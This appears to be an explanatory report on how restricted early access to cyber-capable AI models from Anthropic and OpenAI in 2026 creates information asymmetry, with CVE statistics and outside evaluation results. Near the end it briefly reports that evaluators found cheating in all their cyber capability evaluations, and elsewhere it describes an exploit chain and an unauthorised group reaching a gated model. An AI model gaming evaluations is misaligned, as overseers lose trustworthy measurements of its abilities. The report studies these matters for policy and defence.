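# Information asymmetry created by restricted early access to AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities

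## What is gated early access, and who learns what under it?

Gated early access means giving an AI model to chosen organisations or vetted users while withholding it, or its most dangerous functions, from everyone else. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), adopted it for the models that are best at breaking into computer systems. Both companies want defenders to find and fix weak points in software before attackers have equally strong tools. Under this arrangement, the developer sees what such a model can do, while a few government testing bodies and the program's partners (the organisations the developer has let in) see part of it. Outside researchers, most officials and the public have to rely on what those groups choose to publish.

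This is a case of information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another cannot observe or check. For example, the seller of a used car knows how the engine behaves on a cold morning, but the buyer has to guess. A hospital deciding how fast to replace its old software is in the buyer's position, as is a legislator voting on a rule for AI developers.

### Flaws, exploits and the trouble with telling defenders from attackers

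A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is working code, or a method, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds it or first attacks it. A CVE record is a public entry that identifies a disclosed vulnerability by a standard number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

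*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes one case from discovery to repair. OpenAI's researchers used a security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number to pick an item from a list, the compiler could wrongly assume that the number was within the list's length and leave out the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. The model also found a second flaw, which an attacker would need to escape the sandbox that V8 puts around such memory, and the two together made a usable attack. OpenAI reported the findings privately to Google under coordinated disclosure, the practice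 of telling the maker first and publishing a flaw only after a fix or a deadline. Google repaired the compiler flaw and gave it the number CVE-2026-15903, and until then outsiders had no entry to look up.

An attacker could have used the same search just as well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer about to repair the code or from someone planning to break into it. Refusing to write any exploits would also block defenders, who use them to check whether a flaw is real and whether their repair works. There is also no obvious way to train a model to program well but hack badly. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking strength directly to its general skill with code, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also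 find its flaws.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, shows how responses to the same prompt vary with the user's level of access. One prompt asked for an exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner that checks for outdated versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. Another prompt asked the model to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 refused this even for the verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, built the attack and used it to break into a test server.

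Lack of skill is no longer much of a barrier either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find ways to run their own code on someone else's machine overnight, and had complete, working exploits by morning. An unskilled criminal with the same access could have done this too.

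### The programs, from February to November 2026

OpenAI moved first, starting a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February. People who wanted fewer refusals on security work had to prove their identity. According to Willison (2026), they do this with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. Teams that wanted still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

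Anthropic restricted access much more tightly. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and gave it to the members of Project Glasswing instead of selling it to the public. It named twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were four large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three makers of chips and network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants free use of the model worth as much as $100 million, and said it would give $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

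A week later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would extend its own program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. On 16 April it named 17 participating organisations in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Most were banks and security firms, and five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. Those five could therefore compare both developers' restricted models within ten days of the first announcement.

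On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the kinds of organisation but does not name them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to provide the names when asked.

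That same month Anthropic changed what it withheld by releasing two models together. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as a restricted model and Claude Fable 5 as a version with guardrails for everyone. The US government then began controlling access too. According to the news article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government forced Anthropic to suspend both models and two weeks later cleared Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The article also reports that the government had OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations, which OpenAI did not name.

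By then OpenAI was folding its program into a larger one, Daybreak. *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained for security work. For advanced attacks, the restriction on Red access is the one that matters, because Blue access makes almost no difference. OpenAI tested how often each model complied with requests for such attacks, which included getting around a login and chaining several exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% of the requests, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red access, complied with 95.0%.

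OpenAI added a further level of restricted access on 5 November, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. It first released the model to a small number of approved customers because it feared what the model could do in the wrong hands, Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

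### Invitation against identity check

In April, Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods of deciding who got access looked like opposites. Anthropic picked its partners itself. It told the public in June that what they had in common was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and instead rely on clear criteria and identity checks that it could automate over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, telling reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

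If invited partners maintain code that everybody else runs, one repair protects many people. A developer can also watch 50 accounts more closely than 5,000. But Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, which is too many for an invitation list. Identity checks scale far better, but they establish who somebody is, not what they will do next. OpenAI writes on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the checks to stop all misuse.

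The contrast was also smaller than the publicity suggested. OpenAI gave the thousands of people it admitted in April existing models with fewer refusals. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, an arrangement fairly similar to a consortium.

By December the positions had partly crossed over. Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 to everyone and offers Mythos 5.2 to those who pass its vetting. The two are the same underlying model, as the company states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on top. Security professionals apply for Mythos through a scheme whose rules Anthropic sets out in *Cyber Verification Program*. It has three tiers:

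- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards. They need a photo identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for at most 75 users each, and the target of two weeks is slipping because of high demand.
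- Specialized Access covers attacks on systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks. It allows at most 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

On 30 November the company also gave verified security teams in the US public sector access to Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

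OpenAI's current rules are in some ways tighter than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's guide to the program, individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue with a hardware security key and an identity check, but only organisations can apply for Red. All Red organisations may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. Blue members get no reduction in refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. An individual researcher with a passport may therefore get access to Anthropic's restricted model within a week, though with some safeguards still on, but has no regular way to get access to OpenAI's.

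### What the gate hides

With Mythos Preview, partners got a stronger model than the public did, because Anthropic did not release it publicly at all. Since then, the public has mostly received a model with safeguards, while partners have received the same or a similar model without them. Fable and Mythos are one example. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with stronger protections, even though it was the company's first model to reach Critical, the top level for hacking ability on OpenAI's own risk scale (*Safety overview*, 2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rated one level lower, remained restricted.

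A researcher with an ordinary account can test the safeguards of Fable 5.2 to see what they block, but cannot see what the model would do if the safeguards failed or if someone stole a copy without them. Those two cases make up the larger part of the risk.

The table below shows which of six kinds of information each of five groups has. "Outside researchers" are those to whom neither company has given early access. A dash means that the two companies' announcements and guides do not indicate that the group has that information.

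| | Developer | Government testers | Partners | Outside researchers | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Runs its own tests and decides what to publish | The US and UK institutes received GPT-5.4-Cyber from OpenAI to test its abilities | See what the model finds in their own code, as Anthropic describes | Methods and results that Anthropic put in its system card | The same system card |
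| Unpatched flaws | Knows its own finds, such as over 400 that OpenAI reported in one operating system kernel | – | Know the flaws in their own code | Counts and kinds of product, without names | The same counts |
| Partner identities | Knows all of them | – | Know at least the partners with whom they exchange findings | Eleven outside launch partners of Glasswing; 17 participants in OpenAI's program | The same names |
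| Misuse records | Anthropic retains users' data and has people review automated safety flags | – | – | – | – |
| Safeguard tests | Runs its own | The same two institutes received GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its safeguards | Meet refusals in their own work | Safety testing in Anthropic's system card; refusal rates from OpenAI | The same documents |
| Contract terms | Writes them | – | Can download the terms they accepted from Anthropic | Published rules on eligibility, use and data | The same rules |

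A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The two government testers in the table are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their access was not assured. Axios reported that OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies when it announced the model on 14 April, but two days later OpenAI announced that both institutes had it. The column covers only testers. Other US officials help Anthropic decide on applicants for Specialized Access, so they know things that the testers may not.

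The row on misuse is the emptiest. Anthropic keeps the data of people who use its most capable models so that it can "look for patterns of misuse", according to its explanation of the policy. This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes Anthropic the only party that can tell how well its vetting works. Neither company's guide to its program gives the number of applicants it has turned away or accounts it has closed for abuse.

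People can, in principle, move between columns. An independent researcher who gets Defense Access becomes a user and can see directly what Mythos does. But every use Anthropic lists for its tiers is security work on somebody's systems, and the list doesn't include examining the model itself or the company's statements about it. In June, Anthropic wrote that it planned to give safety testers priority as Glasswing grew.

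### Three gaps

The thin and empty entries in the table have different causes, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

Developers leave some facts unpublished. When OpenAI announced in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found three critical flaws in "a popular database", it did not name the database, evidently because the name would have told attackers where to look while the flaws were still being fixed. That secrecy should end when the fix ships and the CVE record appears. Anthropic's June announcement left out the names of about 190 Glasswing partners and gave no reason. Perhaps naming a water company would make it a more tempting target, though eleven launch partners and the 17 organisations on OpenAI's list seem to have accepted that risk.

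Other facts are public, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic reported in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and OpenAI reported the 95.0% completion rate given above. Both figures may be right. But OpenAI measured its figure on its own internal test, with a model that outsiders cannot run, and Anthropic's is a total across partners, most of which it has not named. Publishing more figures like these would not help much, because checking them requires either an independent evaluator or public evidence that anyone can inspect. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence. CVE-2026-15903 is an example of public evidence, since a sceptical programmer can look up the flaw and study what Google changed.

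Finally, developers only partly disclose how they pick their partners. Anthropic's remark about attacks that could affect 100 million people describes most of the organisations it chose, but does not explain why it chose them over others whose software is just as widely used. The company has since become much more open about its lower tiers. It states that a security firm seeking Red Team Access needs one of four things in its own name: the authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership in an international forum of incident-response teams, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or a recognised testing accreditation. (Smaller firms have a separate list.) Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI names the factors it weighs, but one is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and it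 is hard to see how an applicant could tell in advance whether it meets that one. The guide to Daybreak mentions the separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber but does not list what it depends on.

Unpublished selection rules matter to more than rejected applicants, because the partners are also the main witnesses to what these models can do. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, it quoted Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, who reported that the model took less than a day to do work that its predecessors had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. His experience may well have been typical, but readers can't tell without knowing how OpenAI chose its early testers and what the others reported.

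## Does holding a model back help defenders, and who pays for it?

### The case for a head start

The argument for gating is that it gives defenders time. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and get users to install it. If both sides receive a strong flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers will probably be ahead for a while. Early access lets defenders remove some of the flaws before attackers have anything comparable. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In June it estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. It also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

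Mythos Preview's first findings included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Flaws like these had survived in heavily tested code, so there were presumably many more for the next strong model to find.

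The same argument applies to withholding details of the flaws. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. In its one-month update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that it could not fully describe its partners' findings without putting users at risk. It gave totals and a few examples, and promised more detail once users had widely installed the patches. For many unpatched flaws, it had already published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the written details. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove that it knew of the flaw in April, without revealing the details now.

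Repairs were slow enough to make this caution reasonable. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers and counted 75 patches. Some maintainers asked it to report more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

### What happened to the partners' software

Outsiders can partly check whether the partners used their time well, because CVE records are public. Each record shows when a flaw became public, whose product it affects, how severe it is and often who found it. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used these records to measure the effect of Glasswing. The study needed them because Anthropic publishes only totals and examples. The data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026: 176,384 CVE records and 720 entries that appear only in China's national database.

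Anthropic chose mostly very large American companies as partners, and attackers already favoured their products, so a simple comparison with other software makers would mislead. Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. As an invented example, suppose Chinese firms published 10 flaws a month before the launch and 12 after it, while Glasswing firms went from 30 to 78. The 20% rise among Chinese firms is used to estimate what would have happened anyway, for example because of better public AI tools. Without the program, Glasswing firms would then have reached 36, so the program's estimated effect is the other 42 flaws a month.

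Chinese firms make a useful comparison group because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none can have joined the program unannounced. Mosk compared 267 of them with 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May) from October 2025 to September 2026. After allowing for each firm's usual level and each month's general level, Mosk found that access raised log(1 + N) by 0.784, where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 more per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29.

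The additional flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their expected level. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use over a network without an account roughly doubled. Disclosures of faulty permission checks and other weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as disclosures of memory errors, which AI finds most easily because they make a program crash.

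The timing suggests that the firms were publishing newly found flaws rather than clearing out old reports. A vendor reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own security teams accounted for about 4 published flaws per firm each month before access and 32 after it.

The flood did not slow repairs either, at least where Mosk could observe them. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the fix came out. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The makers of Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users. These figures leave out flaws that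 nobody has yet fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a backlog.

### A smaller share, but the same number

Mosk found no sign that the doubling of disclosures led to more attacks, even though publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication was 1.4% before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already using on the day of publication fell by about 70%.

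Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 other large firms outside China and found no change in the number of exploited flaws, so the fall in the share doesn't show a fall in attacks. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If attackers exploit 2 flaws out of 100 and a company then publishes 300 flaws, of which attackers still exploit 2, the share drops by two thirds although the number of exploited flaws is the same. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established". The Chinese group offers very little data for comparison, because attacks on Chinese products usually come to light late and only eight of the group's flaws were known to have been exploited within three months.

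Still, the result is limited good news. Attackers seem not to have known about the extra flaws or rushed to use them, even though public exploit code for Glasswing firms' products grew by about two thirds. A separate count by the security firm VulnCheck is consistent with this. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of those flaws.

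Mosk cannot yet tell whether the repairs prevented attacks. The zero-days that attackers used between April and September had largely been developed before the launch, and the Glasswing firms have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to see in half a year. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. So far, defenders have repaired many more flaws, but the number that attackers exploit has not measurably fallen.

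### The outside researchers

Large software companies have long run bug bounty programs, in which they pay outside researchers for each valid report of a flaw and usually credit them publicly. Independent researchers did not receive Mythos Preview, so those who searched the partners' code were suddenly competing with in-house teams that had a much better tool.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and measured what share of their work that year was on Glasswing firms' code. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. The chance of being active in a given month did not change. Mosk concludes that the researchers moved to code where they did not have to compete with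 the model, and that some of Glasswing's benefit therefore reached companies outside it.

Only 981 of the researchers had done more than half of their work on Glasswing firms' code, and for them the 57% fall amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. Part of the fall may have started earlier, since they were already finding fewer flaws in that code during 2025. Bounties were also changing for other reasons. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to the AI era. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bounty in January, before Glasswing began (*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, 2026). Mosk did not measure researchers' earnings, so some of them may have moved for the money.

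Independent knowledge of the most widely used software grew in absolute terms. External reports about Glasswing firms' products tripled, from about 18 per firm each month to 54, and most of the increase came from people without a credit in 2024. But in-house finds grew much faster. Mosk's averages imply that the external share of these firms' published flaws fell from 61% to 47%, while the in-house share doubled from 14% to 28%. The remaining records name no finder. Even the 47% overstates independence, because a Google employee who finds a flaw in Apple's software counts as external.

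The shift matters because outside researchers can do things that employees generally cannot. An outsider can write up a flaw, dispute the vendor's account of it and, if the vendor doesn't respond, get a CVE number from an independent issuer and publish anyway. The public now learns about more flaws in Windows or Chrome than it did a year ago, but a larger share of that knowledge passes through the company that wrote the code. We can't tell from CVE counts whether the newcomers understand the code as well as the researchers who left it.

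### The excluded firms and the maintainers

Chinese and Russian software makers could not get early access. They could use Chinese models, but these were much weaker at the relevant work. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in July, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Vulnerability disclosures in Chinese firms' products rose from 157 a month in the half-year before the launch to 193 a month after it, a far smaller rise than in the partners' products. Some displaced researchers also turned to Chinese products, though Mosk had too few cases for a firm estimate.

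Anthropic might not count all of this as harm, since its launch statement argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. But the attacked Chinese products are mostly routers and cameras, which criminals gather into large networks of infected devices that can attack anybody. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a private company.

Restricted access also burdens volunteers who maintain open-source software, even though many of them live in countries where access is allowed. Pesoli and colleagues break the cost of repairing a flaw into stages: producing a candidate report, confirming it, preparing a fix, and getting the maintainer to review and release it. AI makes the first stage very cheap, but the last still takes a maintainer's time, and more reports take more of it. They also warn against letting a few providers control what defenders'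 tools cost, who can use them and whether they can be audited. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, similarly objects that the restrictions on OpenAI's latest model give large vendors a head start and leave independent maintainers to deal with the flaws that automated tools find.

### How much of the rise comes from Mythos?

The estimate of 120% depends a good deal on the comparison. The table converts several of Mosk's regression results into percentages.

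| Comparison in Mosk's study | Extra disclosures at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | about 120% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the Glasswing firms their own growth trend since January 2024 | about 99% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | about 40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretended launch in April 2025 | no effect |

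The last row is reassuring because the method should find no effect where there was no program. The third row deserves more attention than Mosk gives it. Chinese firms lacked access to every American model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February. Once Mosk separates out the effect of Opus 4.6, the effect of Mythos Preview is roughly half as large. Five launch partners also joined OpenAI's program in April, and a monthly comparison cannot distinguish the effects of the two companies' restricted models. The headline figure is best read as the effect of access to the leading American models, of which Mythos Preview was probably the most important.

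The comparison with large non-Chinese firms avoids this problem but has others. Mosk ends it in May because some of these firms may have joined in the June expansion. That leaves only two months of data after the launch, and the estimate of 40% is statistically weak. The groups were also mixed from the start, because the 26 supposed outsiders include Cloudflare, a partner that Anthropic reported in May had found 2,000 bugs. Any of the others could have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted to the program in April. Counting partners as outsiders makes the program look less effective than it was. Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by publishing its list of partners, and by keeping the list secret it is obscuring evidence that might well be in its favour.

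China's disclosure rules raise another doubt. Vendors there must report flaws to a ministry within two days and face limits on what they may share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in the spring, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked better than it was. Mosk checked for such a drop and found that Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after April, while the share that came out through independent issuers barely changed. This doesn't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

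A larger limitation is that the partners have disclosed only some of the flaws they found. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the Glasswing firms, while Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws after the first month. In October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic raised its count to at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, based on a survey of only some partners. Many of these flaws may never be made public. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, has no CVE record at all in Mosk's data, presumably because a bank's in-house software rarely gets one. As Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, Anthropic's public ledger covers only open-source software, so it does not fill the gap either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the partners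 have quietly repaired most of the 129,000 flaws, in which case the public record greatly understates what Glasswing achieved, or whether most are still open, in which case it understates the danger.

A published fix protects only those who install it. Mosk observed when vendors released patches but not when hospitals or households applied them, so the study cannot show how much safer the software in use has become.

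The research group Epoch AI found a similar result with a simpler method. It counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 major vendors and open-source projects and found more than 3.5 times as many in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. The Decoder puts the June figure at about 1,500. Epoch AI had no comparison group, and it cautions that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the jump. Its data page, *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), shows that the rise has since spread well beyond the first partners. All issuers combined published 17,223 records in November 2026, compared with 3,009 a year earlier. Strong models were widely available by then, so a total like this can no longer be used to separate the effect of restricted access from that of AI in general.

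### How much time does the gate buy?

All these figures measure what happens when a company gets the model. The partners would also have had it under a general release, so the figures do not measure the effect of making everyone else wait. The case for gating also requires that attackers lacked an equivalent in the meantime.

Anthropic's restrictions probably did help defenders for a few months. Mosk reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best Chinese models performed on hacking tasks like American models from four to seven months earlier, which fits Anthropic's forecast fairly well. Anthropic's lead over other American developers was shorter. In an academic test on 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, wrote them for 120. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses many such requests, so for much of the head start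 defenders were relying on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restrictions.

The restrictions also failed on the first day, 7 April, when a group of outsiders who met on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview, according to Tech Brew (2026), citing Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group was still using the model when the story came out two weeks later. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

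Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and one harmless leak doesn't make defenders' head start worthless. But a foreign intelligence service with the same access would be very unlikely to tell a journalist, so the absence of other known cases is weak evidence that the restrictions otherwise worked. Even California's state cybersecurity centre relied on the press, citing a Reuters report of 22 April when it described the incident in its bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026).

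## How far have outsiders been able to check the developers' claims?

Outsiders have four ways to check what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their restricted models. They can run their own tests on the model, try to reproduce one of its published discoveries with a publicly available model, audit the evidence behind the developer's conclusions, or look for real-world results, for example in CVE records. Only people the developer has let in can test the model or audit the evidence, so the most direct checks depend on the company whose claims are being checked.

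### Running the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of exercise on Mythos Preview in April and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One kind was capture-the-flag, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025.

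These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps per run. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, within limits. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not tell how it would do against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its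 skill with industrial ones.

Anthropic then gave AISI a later saved version of the same model. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the model became twice as good within weeks. The exact 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with a result, is about 7% to 65% for 3 completions in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the two overlap widely. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. AISI would have needed about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower, which the earlier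 version never finished, make a real improvement more likely, but there were only three.

AISI noted that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, which is a bigger problem for people without access. A public model usually has a version number, so a sceptic can pay for that version and repeat the test. The name "Mythos Preview" covered at least two versions within a few weeks, and outsiders could not get access to either. Epoch AI found that this had confused the debate over whether the model was overhyped, because some doubters had been discussing a version earlier than the April one.

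The score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI gave each run on the simulated networks up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. In AISI's shorter exercises, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take experts eight hours or more, but they are too easy to measure the limit of the model's ability. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some high scores may partly reflect shortcuts.

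### How big was the lead over public models?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first did no better on that measure.

Tests of exploit writing did show a difference between the two. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 and scores how far it gets towards running arbitrary commands on the target. Mosk cites scores from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. The Decoder gives the benchmark's own leaderboard scores as points out of 16, which the table converts into percentages.

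| Source of the ExploitBench scores | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cited by Mosk | 57.2 | 40.7 | 16.5 |
| Leaderboard, with occasional human hints (The Decoder) | 61.9 | 34.4 | 27.5 |
| Leaderboard, without hints (The Decoder) | 59.7 | 26.9 | 32.8 |

Mythos Preview is clearly ahead in every row, but its lead in the last row is twice that in the first. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's own comparison, which puts Mythos Preview at 74.2% on ExploitBench, 17 points above CAISI's figure for the same model. The testers presumably used different tools and limits, so a score quoted without its set-up omits a factor that can change the result by about as much as the gap between the two companies' models.

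The leaderboard is also less independent than it looks, because Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who verified them. The makers can confirm from a transcript that an exploit worked, but it is harder for them to confirm that Anthropic handed over every attempt.

*ExploitGym*, an academic test of 898 flaws, suggests a much smaller lead for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 than the one on V8 alone. The flaws are in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and each task starts with an input that triggers the flaw. Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits, a success rate of 17.5%, and GPT-5.5 produced 120, a rate of 13.4%. If we treat the flaws as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in fifty tries, so the lead was probably real.

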